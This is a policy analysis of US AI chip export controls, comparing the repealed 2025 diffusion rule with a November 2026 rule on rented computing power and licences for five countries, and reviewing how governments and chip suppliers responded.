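The interim final rule formally ended the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, lists the other provisions it removed, including several licence exceptions and the separate entry for model weights on the control list. Developers of closed frontier models so no longer face the prospect of needing a special licence to send weights abroad. BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule: an exception for companies that make advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product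 rule for advanced computing, which lets BIS control chips made in Taiwan.

The new rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of the earlier rules' "AI". BIS changed the label to follow Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term usually refers to AI far beyond human ability, but here it means the same as "AI", so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip.

### Rented computing power

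The largest change concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. This was mostly legal until November 2026. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A company in Shanghai that could not buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in Malaysia from another company.

BIS kept its old interpretation that renting computing power is not an export, but narrowed it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The new control applies when the chips are shipped to the data centre. Anyone who exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to their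 subsidiaries.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. That is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let any middle-tier company import each year without a licence, and far below the size of a frontier training cluster. But BIS cited both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control, and several hundred chips can serve a model to a great many users.

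BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so splitting work among them does not avoid the limit. Unlinked sites count separately. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be useful for answering customers' queries but poorly suited to a single large training run.

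The control also covers a change of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already renting above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable. An operator that bought chips lawfully and rented them out under the 2009 advice can obviously argue that it broke no rule.

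BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user, because it does not see the same threat in them. The exemption spares a large and ordinary part of Chinese internet companies' business. It also makes the control harder to enforce, because chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is running.

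John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule's text is less absolute. BIS will review these licence applications case by case, whereas under the 2023 rule a Chinese subsidiary that wanted to buy the chips for itself faced a presumption of denial. On paper, renting remains open to China on terms that Washington can adjust for each application. BIS could still refuse every application, which would make case-by-case review no different in practice from a presumption of denial.

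### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

American companies are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German company building one there has to apply. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), published in an investors' newsletter on 2 December, called this a carve-out for the big American cloud companies. One argument for the exemption is security, since American prosecutors can easily reach an American parent company. But the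 exemption also steers customers in five growing markets towards American providers, which can cut off their access.

Listing a country also affects its chip designers, though less visibly. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, so that a banned buyer cannot design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. These places include the five, so a chip designer in Singapore will have more trouble getting its products made.

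### How far this is a new middle tier

The five countries are neither embargoed nor free to buy chips. They joined the groups that have needed licences since 2023, which include the Gulf states. This looks like a middle tier, but it resembles the 2025 rule less than it first appears to.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries between free sale and denial | Roughly 150 | Five, plus the groups licensed since 2023 |
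| Reason for being there | Not on the list of 18 allies | Risk of diversion |
| Headquarters that earn better terms | The United States and 18 allies | The United States, for sales to the five |
| Country cap | 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027 | None among the changes BIS lists |
| Rented computing power | Limits on frontier training for companies outside the top tier | Licence above 760 H100s for companies from Macau or D:5 countries |
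| Way to improve | Assurances to double the cap, or validation of individual companies | Less diversion, as Washington judges it |

The 2025 rule would have capped chip purchases by India and Poland by default, but both are now free to buy. The 2026 rule is not meant to stop trustworthy countries from building their own frontier clusters, so it abandons one of the older aims, limiting the number of countries competing in frontier AI. Its remaining aim is to keep chips and computing power from reaching China.

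Now that the cap is gone, the Brazilian company that wanted 20,000 H100s has no ceiling, but it also has no published allowance to rely on. For a company that must order land, power and cooling years ahead, an allowance can be worth more than the chance of a larger licence. Its American competitor in São Paulo needs neither an allowance nor a licence.

Neither rule gave countries a clear way to improve their status. The Carnegie article criticised the diffusion rule for never mentioning that a middle-tier country could join the favoured group, and recommended that Washington offer such a promotion in negotiations. In the 2026 rule, BIS is more explicit about penalties. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system, and individual companies may be cut off altogether. Since diversion is the stated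 reason for listing a country, the obvious thing for a listed country to offer is better policing.

Two of the five offered something of the kind within days. Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub that does not condone the use of its name to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Malaysia has more at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Its government told operators to obey the American rules. It was also looking into alleged re-exports and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once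 Washington had officially explained what it wanted (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

Better policing in these countries may only move smuggling elsewhere. Smuggling had turned up in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and Carnegie warned in May 2025 that it would shift again, perhaps to India or Latin America, if Southeast Asia became harder to smuggle through. Eighteen months later Brazil was on the list, which reflects BIS's judgement of the risk there but does not prove that smugglers had moved. The Secretary can keep adding countries, which suggests that the administration expects to have to add more.

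## The case for tiers and caps

In January 2025 a senior White House official put the American lead over China in AI models at six to 18 months and said "every minute counts", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). The officials who wrote the diffusion rule wanted to protect that lead without giving up the rest of the world as a market. Lennart Heim's RAND paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), describes the problem as how to stay ahead and manage security risks while letting useful technology spread. Unrestricted sales would give up control of the technology, and outright denial would keep it from spreading. Heim mostly defended the rule's compromise between the two, but he admitted in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast from the same month, that nobody could have the benefits of both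 without a tradeoff.

### Why a line around China was not enough

A company can use AI chips located on another continent, so Heim and others worried about data centres in countries that faced no restrictions. Malaysia was the usual example. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity due to be built there within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it was for Chinese customers. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027.

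Chips could also leave the country. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, urged the Trump administration to keep the rule. It argued that Chinese buyers would keep setting up shell companies in third countries unless exporters needed a licence everywhere. Caps would help more crudely by reducing the number of spare chips that could end up in China, even if BIS could not watch every data centre.

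The exception for small orders was an obvious loophole. Anthropic pointed out that the 1,700 H100s it allowed cost about $40 million, and asked BIS to consider a lower limit. Patel and colleagues thought smugglers might keep moving chips in small quantities, though they would leave more of a paper trail.

Supporters also had a worry that had nothing to do with smuggling, which was that the data centres themselves would move abroad. In its fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and that the technology not go offshore. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, told ChinaTalk that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had over a trillion dollars in cash and were courting American AI companies. Anthropic compared the danger to chip manufacturing,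 where the American share of world production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Chips and grid equipment were scarce, so it expected data centres abroad to come at the expense of data centres at home. Within three to five years, it warned, the United States could depend on foreign ones. (Anthropic needs a great deal of computing power itself, so it had an interest in where the scarce chips went.)

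The evidence for this second worry was weaker. According to CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top tier. Heim assumed that officials knew this when they set the shares of computing power that American cloud companies had to keep at home and in the top tier. Those limits would have prevented a future shift in capacity rather than reversed one already under way.

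Preventing diversion does not by itself require a cap, and the rule of November 2026 apparently targeted diversion without one. The case for limiting what India's own companies could buy therefore has to rest largely on the fear of offshoring.

### Why not refuse everyone else

Washington could have closed these routes by refusing chips to every country it did not fully trust. It already required licences for sales to the Gulf, and Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, traces the diffusion rule back to that requirement. The Emirates got some licences after months of negotiation, during which G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner.

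The Biden administration considered this a success because it had drawn an undecided country closer to the United States, but officials did not think they could repeat it country by country. One official told reporters that some countries had faced very significant delays even on orders of as few as 64 chips. Refusing these countries would have been simpler, but American companies would have lost sales, and the countries would have had a strong reason to buy from China once it had chips to export. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while "enabling the broad diffusion and sharing of the benefits with partner countries", as Stoddart reported in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (2025).

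The rule loosened chip export controls for the Gulf and Central Asia, where Patel and colleagues describe the new terms as "far more permissive", but tightened them for most of the middle tier. Complaints about slow licences do not justify that tightening, so supporters had to show that the caps would not get in the way of ordinary buyers.

### Whether 50,000 H100s met ordinary demand

The White House presented the cap as enough for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. It was a lot of chips for the time. Goodrich compared it with the new supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which models nuclear weapons and has 44,000 GPUs. According to CSIS, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An H100 does about three times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, so the cap allowed about six times the computing power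 used to train GPT-4.

Most countries planned nothing close to this. CSIS found that only four middle-tier countries planned more than a gigawatt of AI capacity, compared with nine of the 18 allies. Patel and colleagues judged that national AI projects, in which a government subsidises a local cluster for its universities, hospitals and start-ups, were not a significant market globally.

The White House also said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. This counts orders rather than chips, and one very large order can contain more chips than hundreds of small ones. The cap would have constrained the countries with very large orders.

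Developers measure data centres in megawatts, so converting the cap to megawatts allows a rough comparison with what countries were planning. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a figure of 130 to 180 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would draw 65 to 90 megawatts.

Malaysia's plans far exceeded its cap. CSIS put the country's planned capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. That half alone comes to around 20 times the cap. American cloud companies with universal validated status could have filled some of this capacity without using the cap, but Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia already brought it close to its 7 percent limit, and that Oracle was well past the limits. ByteDance accounted for 628 megawatts, almost a fifth of Malaysia's planned total. The cap would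 have hurt Malaysia more than any other country, which weakens the claim that it left ordinary buyers alone, but a good part of the demand there was Chinese, which supports the claim that the cap would have hindered China.

India had about three gigawatts planned, much of it tied to American cloud companies, which gave it some protection. But Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, also wanted to build a three-gigawatt AI campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Validated status would not have been enough, because the 320,000 H100-equivalents it allowed by 2027 would have drawn at most about 580 megawatts, less than a fifth of the site's power. Newer chips would have used even less because they do more work per watt. Brazil had a similar problem with Scala Data Centers' proposed 4.75-gigawatt "AI City", although that project still needed funding.

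In the Gulf, G42 and its data-centre company Khazna had firm near-term plans for 406 megawatts and longer-term ambitions for about five gigawatts. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, sees the Emirati deal of May 2025 as a sign of a new willingness to use computing power in diplomacy. If the deal's 500,000 chips a year were all B300s, each year's imports would total about 30 billion TPP, or 38 times the diffusion rule's three-year cap. American companies could have brought in part of that outside the cap, but the cap would have limited the Emirates' other buyers.

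The cap would also have constrained smaller markets as chips improved. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cloud company could use up a country's entire cap with one cluster of the newest chips, costing around $1 billion. So 50,000 H100s were probably enough for ordinary demand in most countries in 2025, but by 2027 one sizeable commercial project could have exceeded the cap. CSIS objects that counting the countries affected misses part of the harm, because telling a country it is unlikely to win is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try".

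The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the rule more qualified support in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). It endorsed the security goals and warned that even a short pause in controls could let Chinese companies stockpile chips. But it recommended cap-like limits only for countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and easy access to small quantities of chips for everyone. Limiting only those countries fits the capacity figures better than one cap for 150 countries. Malaysia would not have been capped, but the main worry there was Chinese customers rather than Malaysia's own ambitions, and CNAS also wanted to stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud.

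### What a higher allowance could buy

Caps also gave Washington something to trade. In return for a doubled cap, the White House wanted governments to align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* says validation gave companies in the middle tier a reason to disentangle themselves from Chinese technology. Rhodium Group infers that one aim was to make countries depend on American infrastructure and standards before China had enough chips to offer an alternative.

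Officials believed they had time because China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself. Heim agreed that China's production fell short, but thought the policy was most likely to fail if Washington assumed the shortfall would last.

The doubled cap was a weak reward, though, because it mattered only to countries with mid-sized needs. An allowance of 100,000 chips did nothing for a country that needed 5,000, and Malaysia was planning for many times the allowance. Validation was worth far more, but it went to companies rather than governments. To reward governments, Anthropic suggested letting countries with strong data-centre security and export controls move between tiers, and CSIS proposed an intermediate tier with a larger allowance. For countries with a high risk of smuggling, Anthropic also wanted an agreement with the government before a data centre could hold more than 50,000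 of American companies' chips. The government would have to align its export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling or remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

G42's concessions are the best evidence that this kind of bargaining works, but G42 is unusually rich and made them in a private negotiation while it waited for licences. It is much harder to know whether a published schedule of allowances would have persuaded a less wealthy company, or a government with no large AI project at stake, to make concessions.

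### Complexity and the staff to manage it

Nvidia complained of a "200+ page regulatory morass", and Oracle called the rule "incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last* (2025). Both companies sell what the rule would have restricted. Brookings, which does not sell chips, also describes the limits on the middle tier as "byzantine" in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Even Winter-Levy, who thought much of the concept sound, warned that the rule would need competent administration to avoid excessive delays.

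Delay was a danger because four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) had to approve each validated end user. Data-centre developers borrow heavily and count on customers arriving quickly. CSIS expected that many, facing loan payments on empty buildings, would stop waiting and lease to American cloud companies that already had approval.

Goodrich said that BIS had quite limited means of enforcement and did not know where all the chips and data centres were. He described reports that Nvidia had inspected a data centre once, and that the operators then packed up the chips and shipped them out. He saw this as an argument for the rule, because validated companies would have to keep accounting for their chips. He left open whether the Commerce Department could manage a programme of this size.

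Heim answered that BIS would have fewer licences to process. Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the Emirates, and under the rule one approval would cover most of the world. CSIS thought BIS could then move resources from licensing to enforcement. This is convincing for the Gulf but less so for Malaysia or India, where buyers had needed no licences and BIS would have been starting from nothing. Validation also replaces a decision about each shipment with years of supervision. Supporters shared some of this concern. Anthropic asked for more money for BIS, and CNAS urged policymakers to match any revised rule to what the government could enforce.

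### What supporters claimed about racing

The graded terms for third countries were meant to keep the middle tier from siding with China and, by reserving frontier training for the top tier, to keep new competitors out of the race. Goodrich thought most of these countries would lose little by this. He said Thailand would get more value from spending $5 billion on encouraging the use of AI than on its own AI infrastructure. Egan later similarly argued that access to useful applications would reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. This seems plausible for a country that mainly wants the benefits of AI, but less so for the Emirates, which wants to build the data centres.

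The rule offered China nothing new. Its supporters aimed to make China less able to race and did not claim that the rule would make it less inclined to. Anthropic told the Commerce Department that powerful AI could arrive by 2027 and that the first nation to develop it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". If that is right, it is hard to see what the runner-up would agree to in return for partial access. In Senate testimony for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) said that the Chinese Communist Party seeks control of critical technologies, not coexistence. Anthropic has also argued that engagement with China on AI safety is most likely to succeed if democracies are securely ahead. There was never a chance to test that prediction under the diffusion rule.

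Chinese companies would still have kept some access. The White House said it would permit general-purpose uses, from telecommunications to banking, and ByteDance could keep renting chips from American cloud companies for work other than frontier training. Patel and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because China would be easy to cut off if it depended on American providers. Heim called access on these terms "weaponized interdependence." A Chinese company that understood the arrangement had as much reason to want Chinese chips later as to rent American ones for now.

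## The case for selling widely, and how capped countries reacted

Supporters of tiers and caps feared that American chips would reach the wrong buyers. Opponents argued that a country that cannot get enough American chips will buy Chinese ones or try to make its own, and that Washington will then lose the influence it wanted the caps to protect. Nvidia, Microsoft and the Trump administration all made versions of this argument in 2025. Evidence from the roughly 150 countries in the middle tier only partly supports it.

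### The argument from market share

As a chain of cause and effect, the argument runs like this:

1. A country that Washington restricts buys Chinese chips or pays for an alternative of its own.
2. Its orders bring Chinese suppliers revenue and experience, so their chips get better and cheaper.
3. Countries that Washington never restricted start to buy them too.
4. American companies lose sales that pay for research, and Washington loses the power to attach conditions to chips.

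In May 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation said it expected that once Chinese companies could make competitive chips in volume, they would build data centres across the world and use the revenue and data to out-innovate American companies. It did not expect them to reach that volume in 2025 or 2026, although Beijing had launched a $47.5 billion fund for chip manufacturing in May 2024. By this reasoning, American companies should sign up customers while their product was still clearly better.

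Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar case in a February 2025 blog post. He warned that customers in the middle tier would doubt that they could rely on American supply and would look elsewhere. He compared this to what happened with 5G telephone networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier worldwide.

The comparison is plausible because AI hardware is hard to replace once a country has built on it. According to CSIS, switching involves work such as moving data, retraining staff and rebuilding applications. The difficulty of switching now keeps customers with Nvidia and the American cloud companies, and it would also keep a country that started with Huawei on Huawei.

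David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, held that the country whose technology the world adopts will win the AI race, so turning away friendly buyers helps China. The White House turned this view into policy with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order offers loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance to help American companies win sales abroad.

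The case for selling widely does not require unlimited sales to everyone. Smith wanted to drop the caps on numbers but keep the security standards for data centres, and the Foundation for American Innovation credited the controls on China with buying time. Nvidia and Microsoft also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft needed them for data centres in middle-tier countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Their case could still be right, and it depends on predictions about how other governments will behave, which can be checked.

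### Selling to China as well

The same reasoning can justify some sales to China. In July 2025 Nvidia said it would get licences to sell certain AI chips there again. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to "keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack" because they still relied on it. He said the United States would sell China its fourth-best chips but not its top three, which meant a rival's access was graded by chip performance.

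Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours the technology industry, approved. He thought that blocking the H20, a chip designed to comply with American rules, had sent companies and foreign markets the wrong signal. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that Washington was trying to outcompete China while "solving China's biggest bottleneck on AI development". His group thought the H20 was still among the best chips for running models.

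The two sides disagree about whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Huawei could make as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, it would lose an order, and some experience from filling it, each time Nvidia made a sale. But if Huawei can sell everything it makes, it loses nothing when Nvidia sells there too, and China ends up with more computing power.

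CSIS's projections from early 2025 suggest a shortage of Chinese AI chips. By the end of that year, China would have made 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, while American companies would have deployed 14.3 million AI chips in the United States, most of them more powerful. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites an estimate by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100.

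The best argument for selling during a shortage is that Chinese developers who keep writing software for Nvidia's chips do less to improve the software for Huawei's, which could matter a great deal once Huawei can make more chips. Jensen Huang made the argument as Nvidia's chief executive, saying that the controls had "already largely backfired" and that giving up a market the size of China made no strategic sense. He put Nvidia's share of that market at zero in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Beijing's own restrictions were part of the reason, so the figure does not show what American controls would have done by themselves.

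### What the capped countries said in 2025

On the day BIS published the diffusion rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that it restricted some EU countries. They argued that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy advanced American AI chips without limits. They did not threaten to buy Chinese chips instead.

Poland was one of the 17 EU members outside the top tier. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitter about this, because they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. India and Switzerland had less reason to be surprised, since CSIS traced their placement to India's history of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates, which already needed licences, would welcome clearer terms.

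CSIS predicted that these governments would accept the rule in public, resent it in private, and perhaps form a bloc of their own. It did not expect them to choose between Washington and Beijing. China had started its drive for self-sufficiency after American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, and CSIS thought the rule could have a similar effect on middle-tier countries, even though they would still get some chips.

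At first, capped countries would use up their caps. Governments would have a reason to decide which companies applied for licences, because BIS would approve them on a first-come, first-served basis. Neighbouring countries might also pool their computing power. Later, richer countries could pay for their own chips for a few industrial or commercial tasks, perhaps based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. The aim would be a modest set of chips and models that Washington could not switch off. CSIS did not expect such chips to match Nvidia's, and it acknowledged that most RISC-V work on AI was at an early stage.

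The Diplomat predicted in January 2025 that many countries would eventually accept Chinese help. It said they would hesitate at first because a government that worked too closely with China could lose its chance of a larger allowance or even fall into the bottom tier, and because China's chips were inferior and probably too scarce to export in quantity. It expected the second obstacle to shrink as Chinese chips improved.

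It also argued that the caps would not work, because DeepSeek had trained a leading model on just over 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips while the caps allowed 50,000 H100s. But this undercuts its prediction that capped countries would switch suppliers, because a cap gives a country little reason to switch if it can build a top model with a small part of its allowance. A government might still switch out of resentment, or because it expected the next rule to be worse.

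A buyer in a capped country could also have rented American chips in another country. CSIS expected Australia, a top-tier country with about three gigawatts of planned capacity, to attract demand that Southeast Asia could no longer serve. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur rented Nvidia chips in Sydney, Malaysia would lose the data centre, but the bank would still be using American chips rather than Huawei's.

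Nobody can tell which of these predictions was right, because no country ever reached a cap. Ministers who complained in early 2025 were also bargaining for better terms. A government that meant to buy from Huawei had no need to sign anything before it ran short of chips, so the small number of Chinese chips abroad today does not prove that the caps would have been harmless.

### Whose chips national projects use

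The evidence is better on what governments bought once the caps were gone. The Center for a New American Security's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) lists what the center calls sovereign AI projects, in which a government puts substantial public money into domestic computing power, models or data. By mid-2026 the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union, excluding the United States and China.

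According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 percent of the projects involve infrastructure such as data centres, and Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of those, or roughly 49 of 109. Some of the others use chips from AMD, another American company, and many name no supplier, including a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town. All four companies that CNAS lists as recurring designers of AI chips for these projects are American: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

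The index counts projects, not chips, so a university cluster has the same weight as a national data centre, and it omits purely private purchases. Even so, if many governments had been switching to Huawei, the change should have appeared in this index first, because governments are the buyers most worried about foreign dependence.

Many of the projects are so small that the diffusion rule would hardly have affected them. Poland's Helios supercomputer, which predates the rule, has 464 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. A Polish buyer could have imported that many in one year under the exception for small orders. Oracle's cloud for the government of Abu Dhabi is larger, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Depending on the version of the chip, 4,000 would have used between 18 and 30 percent of the Emirates' cap, or none of it if Oracle had imported them as a universal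 validated end user. These countries therefore had less reason to defect than the protests of early 2025 suggested. The caps would have affected big commercial data centres in Malaysia and India much more, but the index mostly leaves those out.

Governments also kept launching projects after the caps were dropped, announcing more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. India, which the rule would have capped, could now buy freely, yet it added four infrastructure programmes in six months. By mid-2026 it had 11 projects, more than any other country. If the caps had been the main reason for seeking independence, governments should have launched fewer projects once they were gone.

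In February, CNAS (2026) offered the explanation that many countries are hedging in case Washington changes the rules, restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. They had reasons to worry besides chips, including tariff disputes and doubts about alliances. The diffusion rule may have added to their worries, but its withdrawal did not end them, because a country that can buy freely this year has no guarantee that it can next year. This weakens the case for selling widely, since selling more chips does not by itself make the seller more dependable.

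Most governments are not trying to build the world's most powerful AI, however, and may want their own models for the control this gives them. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about 40 percent of national model projects now train a model from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Switzerland's Apertus is well behind the leading models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it outperformed one of Meta's models at this.

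Building its own AI models does not make a country independent of foreign chips. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom built a model with 519 billion weights to reduce the country's reliance on foreign proprietary models, but trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s.

China has made more progress with models than with chips. Before 2025 hardly any national projects used Chinese models. By mid-2026 CNAS had found them in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and a Chinese company helped Kazakhstan build its national model. The diffusion rule would have put all six in the middle tier. American models are still ahead. Meta's Llama was used in 14 of the 25 projects whose developers named the model they started from.

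Chip limits probably did not cause this shift towards Chinese models. The Emirates import huge numbers of American chips and still use Qwen, which anyone can download and run on Nvidia hardware. CSIS had warned that restrictions would push countries towards open models, most of them Chinese, but the shift happened without the caps. A country may therefore adopt a Chinese model even if Washington sells it every chip it wants.

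### Huawei's first foreign customers

There is no reliable public count of the AI chips China has exported. The evidence is mostly announcements and sales efforts, and nearly all of it concerns Huawei.

Malaysia has come closest to switching to Chinese chips. In September 2026 its government was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* called this the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. That was premature, because Malaysia had not announced a supplier and the number of chips was unclear (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*).

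Malaysia could still buy Nvidia's chips without a licence when it was considering Huawei's. BIS imposed a licence requirement two months later. A shortage of American chips therefore does not explain Malaysia's interest in Huawei. The project was meant to give Malaysia more control over national data, and a second supplier would also have given it more leverage with Washington. The episode suggests that some countries will consider Chinese chips even when American ones are freely available. It does not support the idea that restrictions cause countries to switch, though the new licence requirement could make Huawei's offer more attractive.

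The amounts are too small to add much to Huawei's scale. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Even if Malaysia spent its entire budget on Huawei's chips, the order would equal about 4 percent of that. CSIS valued one country's full cap at roughly $1.25 billion over three years. If ten countries each spent that much on Huawei instead of Nvidia, they would add about $4 billion a year. That would matter, but Huawei would need spare chips to sell them. For now, Huawei's scale depends far more on demand inside China than on demand from the middle tier.

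Huawei is nonetheless looking for customers abroad. In June, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) described its interest in Latin America. In September, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) named Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets. On 30 November, Huawei's cloud business began selling computing time on its newer Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026).

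Huawei may find it easier to win foreign customers by renting out its chips than by selling them. Customers do not have to buy unfamiliar machines, and Huawei can move scarce chips from one customer to another. If the chips stay in China, they will not appear in export figures, which would then understate how many foreign companies rely on them.

How soon Huawei can supply other countries in volume depends on whether it catches up with Nvidia, which is also improving. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans more powerful chips, larger clusters and better software. But Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell. A buyer with limited electricity would have to give up a lot of computing power if it chose Huawei to avoid American conditions.

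### The five countries named in November 2026

The November 2026 rule gave a second chance to see how countries react, this time to licences without a published cap. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil had all been free to buy chips and now needed licences. In the first weeks, none of their governments announced a move to Chinese suppliers.

Thailand was the most accommodating. According to Ang, its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, the company under investigation over Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks with the chips missing.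 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, mainly defended its reputation and asked for continued access.

Brazil's government was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, pointed out that the licences could delay a supercomputer for the federal government and private data centres. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained that BIS never explained why it had grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries. Without an explanation, Brazil cannot easily work out how to get off the list. The Brazilian Report thought the most likely reason was a project under construction at the port of Pecém, which it linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

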